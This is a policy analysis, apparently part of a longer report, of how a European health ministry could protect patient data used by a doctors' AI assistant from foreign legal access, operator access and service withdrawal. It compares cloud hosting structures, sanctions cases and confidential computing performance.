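heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* also reports an analysis by the lawyers Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider, who draw a different practical conclusion from the opinion and argue that European organisations can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully. They say an abstract risk of American access doesn't make a provider unreliable without proof that the provider systematically breaks European law. Their argument is about compliance with data protection law, but a ministry can comply and still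 have files that a foreign state could obtain.

### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, told French senators under oath on 10 June 2025 that he could give no guarantee against American access to data held for French public bodies. He was answering a question from Dany Wattebled, the rapporteur of an inquiry into public procurement, about data that these bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing agency.

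Carniaux said that Microsoft examines every demand, rejects those without a proper legal basis and tries to redirect the authorities to the customer, but must comply with valid orders. A colleague, Pierre Lagarde, told the senators that Microsoft had been committed since January 2025 to keeping European customers' data in the EU.

Carniaux's answer is useful evidence of how Microsoft reads American law, because he had a strong commercial reason to give the guarantee if the company's lawyers had thought it safe. It doesn't prove that American authorities could get data from every French subsidiary. Microsoft France mainly sells and supports a service that the wider Microsoft group runs, whereas Amazon's German companies operate their own cloud.

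### Could local directors refuse?

If an American court ordered Amazon to produce the health ministry's files and Amazon passed the order on to its German directors, they could answer that EU law forbids the disclosure. Defenders of local subsidiaries can point out that investigators must first persuade the judge that the parent controls the data. Even then, genuine inability to comply is a defence against contempt, and the parent could try it if the directors had lawfully refused its request.

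Inability to comply with a court order is a real defence but not a dependable one. A parent company that can replace its subsidiary's directors may still have ways to comply, and American courts are sceptical of companies that deliberately make themselves unable to do so. The parent would also have to keep fighting the order while paying daily fines, perhaps to protect one foreign ministry among thousands of clients.

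The weight a judge gives the refusal probably depends on how severely disclosure would be punished. In 1968 an American appeals court considered a demand for records that First National City Bank kept in Germany. The bank argued that its German customers could sue it for breaking bank secrecy. According to University of Cologne scholars, the court weighed the two countries' interests and the hardship for the bank, and ruled for the investigators, partly because the bank risked only civil liability under German law, not criminal punishment.

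Subsidiaries could have a stronger case for refusing foreign orders for patient data. In Germany, employees of a hosting company who reveal patients' secrets without authority can face up to a year in prison, on top of any GDPR fine for the company. But in the OVHcloud case, the Ontario judge gave little weight to a French criminal law because France rarely enforced it. European states that want directors of local subsidiaries to be able to refuse might need to prosecute someone first, which could mean punishing people at a company caught between two legal systems.

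The defence is even weaker against intelligence orders. The Cologne scholars note that Section 702 has no procedure like the CLOUD Act's for raising conflicts with foreign law, and that it applies regardless of any other legal provision.

Amazon's structure would help the health ministry most with everyday access, since support staff in other countries could no longer open its files. It would do much less against an order to the parent company. The ministry would then depend on whether the German staff were technically able to read the data and whether they were willing to refuse the order.

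### S3NS, Bleu and Delos

Licensed operators go further, because the American company no longer owns the firm that runs the service.

| Operator | Owner | Technology | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS | Thales, a French defence and technology group, with a minority stake for Google | Google Cloud | French companies and public bodies |
| Bleu | Orange, the telecoms company, and Capgemini, an IT services firm, both French | Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365 | French public bodies and operators of essential services |
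| Delos | SAP | Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365 | German public sector |

Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026) warns French buyers that the American providers use the same terms for very different products. S3NS alone sells two different services. In one, its own staff run Google's software in separate French data centres. In the other, Google runs its ordinary Paris region and S3NS holds encryption keys, so the ministry would still be using a region run by a foreign provider.

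In the fully separate version, the operator's employees hold the administrator credentials. Google or Microsoft supplies the software, security fixes, new features and expert help, but its staff don't normally log in. S3NS receives Google's updates in a quarantined area and tests them before installing them. This makes it harder for an American company to reach the data in the ordinary course of business, and so harder for a judge to find that it controls the data. The risks that updates might stop or contain something unwanted are separate problems.

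The three operators have reached different stages. S3NS obtained France's demanding SecNumCloud security certificate in December 2025. Bleu, which began commercial operations in January 2024, was still working towards it at the time. Delos is the most relevant to the ministry's AI assistant because SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that they would use it to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies, with a launch planned for 2026.

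An American order to Google or Microsoft would probably fail against such a cloud, for much the same reason as with the T-Systems trust. Investigators would then have to turn to the operator or its owners, all of which do business in the United States. Thales and Capgemini employ thousands of people there, and SAP earns a large part of its revenue there.

The Cologne scholars looked at European companies in this position. American courts can have specific jurisdiction over a foreign company, which covers disputes that arise from what the company does in the United States, or general jurisdiction, which covers any dispute but requires much closer ties to the country.

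The opinion's example of specific jurisdiction shows how little contact with the United States can be enough for a lawsuit there. Scrutinizer, a German software company, had no American office and charged its customers in euros. In 2018 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court (not the Supreme Court, as the opinion says), allowed an American company to sue it in the United States. The court's reason was that Scrutinizer had knowingly served 156 American customers through an English-language website that it hadn't closed to them. But that trademark dispute was connected with Scrutinizer's American sales, and a demand for a European health ministry's files would usually have no such connection.

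General jurisdiction is harder to establish. In *Daimler* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to let Argentine plaintiffs sue the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina, even though a Daimler subsidiary sold cars in California. The Court held that, for general jurisdiction, a company must be essentially "at home" in the place where plaintiffs sue it. The scholars conclude that an American subsidiary alone is not enough, although a branch of the parent company might be. The "at home" requirement makes even the branch doubtful.

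These rules favour Thales and SAP, and heise's summary of the opinion overstates how general the risk to purely European companies is. But a company may comply before any court has decided whether it must. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) notes that OVHcloud has publicly acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. A group that sells to the American government, or needs American licences for its products, has reasons to cooperate whether or not American courts have jurisdiction over it.

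The European Commission's proposed cloud law also takes ownership into account. It has four levels, and the Commission expects the lowest to cover about 70% of public contracts. Propp explains that subsidiaries of American companies could meet most of that level's requirements. From the third level up, a provider could not be controlled by a non-EU country or a company based in one. S3NS, Bleu and Delos might therefore qualify for contracts that Amazon's German companies could not, unless an exception applied.

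A licensed operator protects the health ministry against a court order better than any other structure that uses American technology. The ministry should still ask who owns the operator, what those owners sell in the United States, and whether the licensor's staff ever get temporary access to fix a fault.

### The blocked sale of Solvinity

Local ownership ends if the company is sold to a foreign buyer. In November 2025 Kyndryl, an American IT company, agreed to buy the Dutch cloud provider Solvinity for about €100 million. Solvinity hosts DigiD, the login Dutch citizens use for tax, pension and healthcare services, as well as the government's message portal for citizens and its channel for business filings. *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these systems as the backbone of Dutch public digital infrastructure.

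The sale of Solvinity would have made a local provider the subsidiary of an American company, while its servers stayed in the same country. According to CSIS, the main Dutch concern was that the CLOUD Act would then apply to the data. The Dutch parliament recommended taking DigiD away from Solvinity before any takeover, and a journalist and the foundation Privacy First went to court over the sale.

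CSIS reports that regulators cleared the deal in February 2026, but that decision was about competition. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, found that the concerns about the deal were not about competition and shared its results with the Bureau for Investment Screening, which assesses national security risks. Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider* (2026) explains that state secretary Willemijn Aerdts followed the bureau's advice and banned the purchase on 25 May under a screening law for the telecoms sector. It was the bureau's first rejection of an American takeover.

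Aerdts called the decision country-neutral and praised American technology companies' contribution to the Dutch economy. Kyndryl was "extremely disappointed" and stressed its long history of running critical systems in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Strong reactions after Netherlands blocks US takeover of Solvinity, DigiD operator* (2026). In June, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat told parliament that Solvinity and a Luxembourg company, Host Lux, had filed formal objections. A hearing on a request for interim relief was set for 6 July, according to the ministry's *Kamerbrief vertrouwelijke informatievoorziening over Solvinity* (2026).

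The ban is the clearest sign so far of how a European government views a local subsidiary with an American parent, but it is not a finding about American law. Aerdts had to establish only that the purchase might endanger the public interest, not that an American court would order Kyndryl to produce DigiD data or that Kyndryl would be able to.

If the health ministry chose a local host, it would have to plan for the same event. It could insist on a contract that lets it leave if the owner changes, but it might not learn in time how its government viewed a sale. Under the Dutch telecoms law, officials say nothing publicly about notifications, investigations or decisions unless the government bans a takeover, as the state secretary reminded parliament in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). The Solvinity review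 took six months from Kyndryl's notification to the ban, and moving to another host could take the ministry far longer.

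## Operator access and the power to withdraw a service

Solvinity stayed Dutch-owned, but every host needs people to run its machines, and some of them may work in another country or for another company. Operator access is the ability of people who run, support or update a system to see or change its contents. A foreign state could exploit it by recruiting or pressuring one employee, without sending the host an order. The service also depends on these people and suppliers, so a government that can make them stop work can shut it down.

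### Who can reach a running system

An administrator with full rights over a server can normally read any unencrypted data on it and change how it behaves. Large providers therefore try to give their administrators no permanent access to customers' data. Staff request rights for one task, the rights expire, and the system logs what they did. Logs don't prevent misuse, and they help only if the administrator can't alter them and someone competent reads them. Some providers also hire only local residents for these jobs, as Amazon does for its European cloud, which gives foreign governments fewer ways to pressure staff. But residents can have relatives, passports or bank accounts elsewhere, so the employer still has to vet them.

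Support engineers log in when local staff can't fix a fault. They may need an error log or a copy of a machine's memory, and either could contain part of a patient's file. The usual safeguard is to require the customer's approval. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, for example, lets the customer accept or reject the engineer's request. The health ministry would need someone who understood the request well enough to refuse it, possibly at night while the doctors' AI assistant was down. Microsoft's documentation also says that Lockbox doesn't apply to some emergencies or to legal demands for data, so it wouldn't protect the data from a warrant.

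A software supplier's updates run with the same powers as the program they replace, even if the supplier never logs in. For basic cloud software, that can mean control of the whole machine. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to a network management program from SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, including US government departments. Updates can also do damage by accident, as in July 2024, when a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals.

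Operators can hold updates in a separate area and test them before installing them, as S3NS does with Google's. But testers will notice a crash far more easily than deliberately hidden code, and testing delays fixes for known flaws. Suppliers also tend to learn about flaws before their customers, and Propp notes that American and Chinese laws can require companies to report flaws to the government before anyone has exploited them.

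Many systems also send their makers diagnostic data, such as crash reports and records of which features people use. In 2018 a study for the Dutch justice ministry found that Microsoft Office collected data on up to 25,000 kinds of event and sent it to the United States. Some of this data could include email subject lines or parts of sentences. Microsoft later changed its products and its contract with the Dutch government.

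A customer can switch off such collection if the supplier offers the setting and it works as described. Disconnecting the system from the internet is more reliable, but the supplier must sell a version that runs offline, and engineers elsewhere can no longer diagnose faults. Some processors can also keep data unreadable to the people who run the machine, which would reduce the need to trust those people.

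### TikTok's staff in China

TikTok is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. It told Ireland's data protection regulator, which leads on TikTok for the EU, that it did not store European users' data in China. The data was in Singapore and the United States, but ByteDance group employees in China could open it remotely. On 2 May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that this remote access had broken the GDPR and fined TikTok €530 million. Of this, €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for not telling users about them in its 2021 privacy policy, which did not name China or mention remote access.

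TikTok argued that Chinese authorities have no legal power to demand data stored outside China, and that it had added safeguards to the standard contractual clauses. In a summary of its decision, the Data Protection Commission (2025) answered that remote access still meant processing the data on computers in China. TikTok's own assessment had found that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short of EU standards. The regulator concluded that the company had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection.

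That finding concerns TikTok's own checks and does not establish that the Chinese state read anyone's data. Christine Grahn, who runs TikTok's European public policy, wrote that the company had never received a request for European data from Chinese authorities, and that the regulator's report recorded this (Grahn 2025, *Our Response to the Irish Data Protection Commission Decision on Data Transfers*). China's foreign ministry said Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, according to The Brussels Times' *China denies data access after EU imposes fine on TikTok*.

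In April 2025, just before the decision, TikTok told the regulator that some European data had been on servers in China, contrary to its evidence throughout the inquiry, which had begun in September 2021. It had discovered the problem in February and said it had since deleted the data. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July. TikTok may well have believed its earlier evidence, but if so, it did not know where all its data was. A host that promises a customer that its staff are in particular locations could be similarly mistaken.

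TikTok says the decision ignored the protections it began introducing in 2023 under Project Clover, a €12 billion programme. According to Grahn, staff in China can no longer access European users' phone numbers, email addresses or IP addresses in its European data store, and they can access other data only after the company has removed identifying details. NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, monitors the controls. Its monitoring is better evidence than TikTok's word alone, though TikTok pays for the programme that NCC Group checks.

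The Irish courts have partly accepted TikTok's complaint. The order to stop the transfers never took effect because the courts paused it while TikTok appealed. In the High Court case *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), the company argued that complying would cost it billions of euros, and the regulator argued that continued transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. The Supreme Court later left the pause in place, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok*.

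In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. According to a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the judge accepted two of the company's criticisms, that the regulator should have considered a third expert opinion on Chinese law and that it had given no reasons for concluding that Project Clover didn't justify a different remedy. The court therefore sent the question of what TikTok must do back to the regulator.

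An Irish court left TikTok's fine in place but told the regulator to reconsider its ban on data transfers to China, and TikTok can keep transferring data in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). The judge also dealt with the fines in a separate ruling on 30 June (Mulcahy, 2026, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*). The regulator said it would decide on fresh sanctions "in the coming period" (The News International, 2026, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*). Nearly five years after it began, the inquiry had not stopped anyone in China from opening the data.

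### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

The US Defense Department requires anyone handling its sensitive cloud data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had nevertheless used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud for nearly a decade. The systems held data rated just below classified, some of which directly supported military operations.

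Microsoft satisfied the rule by having Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", enter commands for engineers in China. An engineer who took on a repair job met an escort in an online call and sent the commands to enter. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month with Microsoft staff in China. The contractor had advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour, with a clearance required but technical skills only "highly preferred".

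The escorts could therefore see every command without necessarily understanding it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorting "just allows for there to be a recording and a witness." He thought that foreign staff posed no extra threat and could disrupt only a limited range of systems. But federal guidelines for maintenance on government premises require escorts to be technically qualified. The manager who negotiated with federal officials said Microsoft had rejected hiring Americans to do the work directly because of the cost.

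Microsoft said its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked requests for safety. A former Microsoft vice president said audit logs could alert the company or the government to problems. These controls offer some protection, and ProPublica did not show that any engineer had misused the arrangement. But the risk is hard to dismiss, because someone in China would find it difficult to refuse a request from state intelligence.

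The Japan Times (2025) reported that within days Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the US military. ProPublica then found that Microsoft had used similar support for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the company said it would take similar steps there. Amazon and Oracle said they used no staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme.

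Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and ordered an investigation and an outside audit, according to ProPublica. In September, ProPublica reported, the department barred companies from using staff in China and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. A law that President Trump signed in December extends the ban to people in Russia, Iran and North Korea and to indirect access. The Pentagon did not reply when ProPublica asked about the investigation and audit that month.

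Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. But the security plan it submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained, and the department's former chief information officer said the arrangement came as a surprise. Few customers have more bargaining power than the Pentagon, and its rules already forbade foreign access. A health ministry that wants only local staff on its system would need a contract that covers the people who give instructions as well as those who type them, and that gives the ministry the right to inspect the records.

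### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Governments can also use sanctions to end a service. When the United States puts someone on its main sanctions list, American companies may not supply that person with goods or services, and deliberate violations are a crime. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing such sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which sits in The Hague and had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The United States first sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, then four judges in June. By the end of the year it had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors.

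The officials lost more than American services. PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) reports that Khan lost access to his email and bank accounts. The court's American staff learned that they risked arrest if they travelled home, and some NGOs stopped working with the court. Propp writes that the measures cut officials off from Visa and Mastercard payments and from Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com. Booking.com is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent company.

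The dispute over Khan's email is about who closed the account. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled it, and Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to ...", JusticeInfo reported. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* and Techzine carried the same denial. According to Techzine, Microsoft said that while "disconnecting" Khan, it had stayed in touch with the court to keep the court's services running.

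Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about its dealings with the court and asked to correct it. It still maintained that the court had decided who had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. The court was the customer and Khan was one of its users, so Microsoft could keep serving the court while Khan's account disappeared. Even if a court employee closed the account, the sanctions were probably the reason, since Microsoft could not lawfully keep supplying Khan. The public record doesn't show what Microsoft told the court would happen if the account stayed open. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source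 package developed by a German state-owned company.

A local host would have protected Khan's email better, but not completely. The order also allows sanctions on anyone of any nationality who gives a listed person material or technological support. A European company that sells in dollars or uses American suppliers might therefore drop a sanctioned customer on its own initiative, as some European banks have. An EU blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The EU used the statute in 2018 against American sanctions on Iran, but Propp judges that it has not been notably effective.

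### Suspensions without an American order

In September 2025 Microsoft chose to disable a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, as Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

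Microsoft said it reached this conclusion from its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's content. Records of which services a customer uses, and how much storage, can evidently reveal a good deal about what it is doing. Many people welcomed the decision, but it also shows that a provider can withdraw a service for breach of terms that it largely writes itself. Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

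European law can have the same effect on customers elsewhere. Propp notes that EU sanctions have led an American cloud provider to suspend a sanctioned customer outside the EU. The best-known case is Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds about 49%. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and within days Microsoft blocked the company's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had paid for, and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

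The two suspensions suggest that a customer's bargaining position matters a great deal. Nayara could turn to a court in its own country that had power over Microsoft's Indian business. A European ministry would have the same advantage, as well as Microsoft's promise to fight a suspension order. But Nayara went to court only after losing its email, and a hospital's AI assistant could be out of use throughout a similar delay.

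### Running without the supplier

How quickly a withdrawal would affect a customer depends on what the supplier provides. An ordinary cloud service can stop at once, while an isolated one running on machines the supplier doesn't own would decline more slowly.

No operator appears to have published results from a long test of running without its supplier, so the best guide is the time limits that companies and certifiers set for ordinary products.

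| What stops arriving | Published limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Licence checks for Microsoft 365 desktop programs | 30 days | Users can read and print documents but not edit them |
| Connection to Microsoft for Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own servers | 30 days | Existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer can't create new ones |
| Fixes for high-risk security flaws | 30 days under the traditional rules of FedRAMP, the US government's cloud approval scheme | The service no longer meets the scheme's requirements |
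| New certificates that let browsers trust a website | 200 days at most, since March 2026 | Browsers warn users not to connect |
| Replacement servers | Five to six years, the working life that large providers assume in their accounts | Capacity shrinks as machines fail |

A customer can negotiate some of these limits away. Microsoft also sells a disconnected version of Azure Local, and Google advertises an isolated version of its cloud that can stay offline permanently. Even offline, that version depends on Google to keep producing updates, which someone has to bring in by hand. The operator can get certificates from another authority but has to arrange that beforehand.

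Security fixes are the hardest thing to replace. Attackers study each new fix to learn which flaw it repairs, so a system that no longer receives fixes becomes easier to break into each month. Isolation from the internet slows this, but the ministry's assistant has to connect to hospitals, and an attacker could get in through one of them. A ministry in that position might have good reason to turn the service off even if it could keep it running.

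The suppliers' answer is to leave copies of their source code in Europe, as Amazon has done. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to store backup copies in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services. The copies would help an operator fix a flaw it already knew about. Finding new flaws and maintaining millions of lines of unfamiliar code would be harder, and Bleu or Delos would have to do it with far fewer engineers than Microsoft has.

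France's SecNumCloud rules require a certified provider to be able to keep its service running with its own skills or adequate alternatives, but they set no minimum duration. Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency that runs the scheme, wrote in January 2026 that certified services built on foreign technology could still lose access to updates, and that no European provider controls everything it depends on.

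Russia offers some evidence of what happens when foreign suppliers withdraw. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Western suppliers stopped selling and supporting their products in Russia, but Russian companies kept using software installed on their own machines, often without official updates. They could not do the same with cloud services. In March 2024, when an EU ban on supplying business software took effect, Microsoft began cutting off Russian companies' cloud accounts. A complete and sudden cut-off would be worse, because Russian companies could still buy hardware through third countries and had two years' warning.

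Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with Russian owners, went bankrupt in April 2022, within weeks of American and British sanctions that led other banks and suppliers to stop serving it. Being in the EU and under Dutch supervision did not protect it from its suppliers' decisions.

If the health ministry used a foreign-owned local region, an order to the provider could end the assistant the same day. Amazon's German companies or a licensed operator could probably keep it running for months, though Amazon's German directors would have to be willing to ignore instructions from Seattle. With fully local hosting on open-source software, the ministry could still get fixes from developers in other countries, although the processors would almost certainly be American designs. Whichever it chose, the ministry would need an up-to-date copy of the patient files in a format another system could read,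 and a simpler way for doctors to search them.

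## Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption can make a patient's file unreadable to an administrator in another country who opens it despite a contract forbidding this. It scrambles the data with a key, a long secret number, and only someone with the right key can make the data readable again. How well this protects the health ministry depends on who holds the key and whether anyone has to use it on a machine the provider controls.

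Data can be stored on a disk or in a backup, moving over a network, or in use, which means it is in a computer's working memory while a program searches it or calculates with it. Large cloud providers routinely encrypt stored and moving data, but by default they also hold the keys, so they can decrypt a customer's files for a court.

### Keys the provider does not hold

Customer-held keys stay with the customer, or with a third party it trusts, outside the provider's control. Providers sell several arrangements under similar names, and some do not meet this definition. With "bring your own key", the customer creates a key and uploads it to the provider's key service. The provider's machines then have the key until the customer deletes it.

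With external key management, the main key stays on a device that the customer or a third party runs. The provider encrypts each file with a separate key, which it stores only in encrypted form. To open the file, the provider's software sends the encrypted key to the device, which decrypts it and sends it back. S3NS acts as the third party when it holds keys for customers of Google's ordinary Paris region.

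With client-side encryption, the customer encrypts its files before uploading them and never sends the provider a key. A warrant served on the provider then produces only scrambled data. This protects the files best, but the provider can do little except store them. It can't search them or pass them to an AI model.

External key management keeps those functions, but a file is readable in the provider's memory while the provider's software works on it. The customer's key device has to approve requests automatically, because a hospital system may send thousands an hour, and a request made for a doctor can look much like one made to satisfy a court order. Google attaches a reason to each request, but its own software supplies that reason. Revoking the key locks data still in storage but cannot undo the provider's earlier access.

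An AI assistant runs into this limit with every question, because a language model turns words into numbers and does arithmetic on them, and ordinary encryption destroys the patterns that the arithmetic depends on. The doctor's question and the relevant parts of the patient's file therefore have to be readable while the model works. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate on data that stays encrypted, but it is still far too slow for everyday use with a large language model.

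### What the European regulators concluded

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reached much the same conclusion after *Schrems II*. In the final version of its Recommendations 01/2020, the EDPB (2021) assessed, in seven example cases, whether technical measures could make up for a foreign law that gives authorities too much access.

Encryption can keep stored data out of a foreign state's reach, but only under strict conditions. The customer must encrypt the data before sending it, and the keys must stay with the customer or with someone it trusts in the European Economic Area or a country with equivalent protection. The encryption must also withstand the foreign state's resources for as long as the data needs to stay confidential, since an agency may keep encrypted data until it can decrypt it. A psychiatric diagnosis can stay sensitive for a lifetime, so the ministry would need encryption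 designed to resist future quantum computers.

The Board came to the opposite conclusion about cloud providers that need readable data to do their work. It said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" if foreign authorities' powers go beyond what is necessary and proportionate and apply to the data in practice. Encrypting the data in storage and in transit is not enough if the provider has the keys. The Board took the same view of remote access by a foreign company in the same corporate group. It also warned that an American company's duties under Section 702 may extend to handing over keys.

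One of the Board's exceptions covers data from which the customer has removed names and other identifiers, provided that only the customer can reverse the process. The ministry may not be able to rely on it, because the Board warns that physical, genetic or social details can identify a person without a name. Medical notes are full of such details, and doctors would type more of them into the assistant.

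The recommendations concern transfers abroad, so they have less force while the third EU–US framework covers the American companies that joined it. They would matter much more if the Court of Justice struck the framework down. The Board also says that organisations may need the same measures under the GDPR's general security rules, even for data that stays in Europe.

Later guidance for public bodies has focused more on contracts. A report by the EDPB (2023) described how public bodies struggled to negotiate tailored terms with cloud providers and to control subcontractors. It also raised the issues of access by foreign authorities and the collection of diagnostic data, and listed points to settle before signing a contract.

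The 2021 text does not rule out future technology that would let a provider process data without being able to read it. Confidential computing is the main candidate, but none of the Board's seven cases covers it.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data.

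Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which behave like whole computers even though many share one server. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the server's resources among them. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on the server.

If the ministry ran its assistant in a confidential virtual machine, the processor would create a key for that machine and use it to encrypt everything the machine wrote to memory. The hypervisor could still start, pause and stop the machine, but it would never have the key. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

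As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its software by calculating a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code. The fingerprint may not cover all the software. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), a survey of these services, that AMD's measurement typically includes only the small program that starts the virtual machine. The customer's setup needs extra steps to include the operating system.

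The processor then produces an attestation, a signed statement about the software running in the protected area. It contains the fingerprint, the version numbers of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and a value the customer chose, such as a random number that shows the statement is new. A chain of certificates links the signature to the chip maker.

The ministry, or a service acting for it, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one calculated from its own copy of the software. It can also reject a chip whose firmware is out of date.

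The ministry's key server releases the key to the patient files only after these checks, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. The machine decrypts the records it needs, writes the answer and encrypts it for the doctor. If the provider had changed the software, the fingerprint would not match and the ministry would keep the key. This fixes the main weakness of external key management, because the key server can now verify which program is requesting the key.

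Large language models run mostly on AI accelerators, separate chips that do many calculations at once, so the protection has to extend beyond the processor. Nvidia's recent accelerators have a confidential mode that encrypts the connection to the processor, and the newest can also encrypt connections among several accelerators. The accelerator produces its own attestation, so the ministry would check evidence from two chip makers. The mode also protects the model weights, which matters if a company does not want the host to copy its model.

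Germany's national agency for digital health care, gematik, already requires confidential computing for electronic patient records, according to Eisoldt and colleagues. The company running the servers must be technically unable to access the encryption keys or build profiles of patients.

### How much slower it is

Published measurements suggest that confidential computing slows AI systems only slightly if the operator sets them up well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput, the amount of text processed per second, for language models running on Nvidia's H100 accelerators in confidential mode. The loss shrank as inputs grew longer and the system handled more requests together. The paper also found that running models on protected Intel processors without an accelerator could be cheaper or more secure in some cases.

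The loss of throughput can be even smaller on Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with confidential computing on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four accelerators and about 3% on eight. With standard, untuned software, the loss could reach 30–40%.

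Confidential computing hardly slows calculations, but it does slow communication, because the processor has to encrypt every instruction it sends to the accelerator. Sending one task took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In an artificial test, bundling tasks cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures, although they note that Nvidia reports similar ones. They did not measure how long attestation takes or how much it delays a machine's start. They also assumed that the protection works and measured only its overhead.

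The ministry's assistant may not perform as well as the best test results. Long inputs with short outputs were among the high-overhead cases in Asad and Grunseid's tests, and a doctor's question about a long patient file is likely to be one of them.

Confidential computing also slows servers that change models often. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a server that kept swapping models in and out of one accelerator. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, so the protected server did roughly 30–40% less work, because it had to encrypt and decrypt each model every time it loaded one. A ministry that ran a single model all day would avoid most of this slowdown.

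*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap in throughput with and without protection, but the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on. The ministry should therefore plan separately for busy periods and measure its own workload at the hour when most doctors log in. More hardware would make up for even a 40% loss in throughput, so speed is no longer a good reason to reject confidential computing.

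### Who the customer still has to trust

Confidential computing is meant to stop the cloud operator from reading the data, but several other parties, most of them American, can still read it.

| Party | What the customer relies on it for | Where it is usually based | Could a state order it to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sound hardware and firmware, and safe signing keys | United States for Intel, AMD and Nvidia | Possibly, but American courts have not settled how far |
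| Attestation service | An honest check of the signed statement | United States, unless the customer runs its own | Yes, at least to stop serving a customer |
| Author of the software and updates | Code that does not leak the data | United States for the large clouds, anywhere for open-source software | Yes in some countries, such as Britain |
| Whoever has physical custody | Keeping intruders away from the machines | The country of the data centre, though the owner may be foreign | Yes, by the local state, and often by the owner's |

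The chip maker is the hardest party to replace. The deepest layers of the protection are closed-source, so customers can't inspect them or build them themselves. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper about testing AI models confidentially, argues that customers need only limited trust in the chip maker. Every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so an operator can't give one victim a special version, and the attestation shows which version is running.

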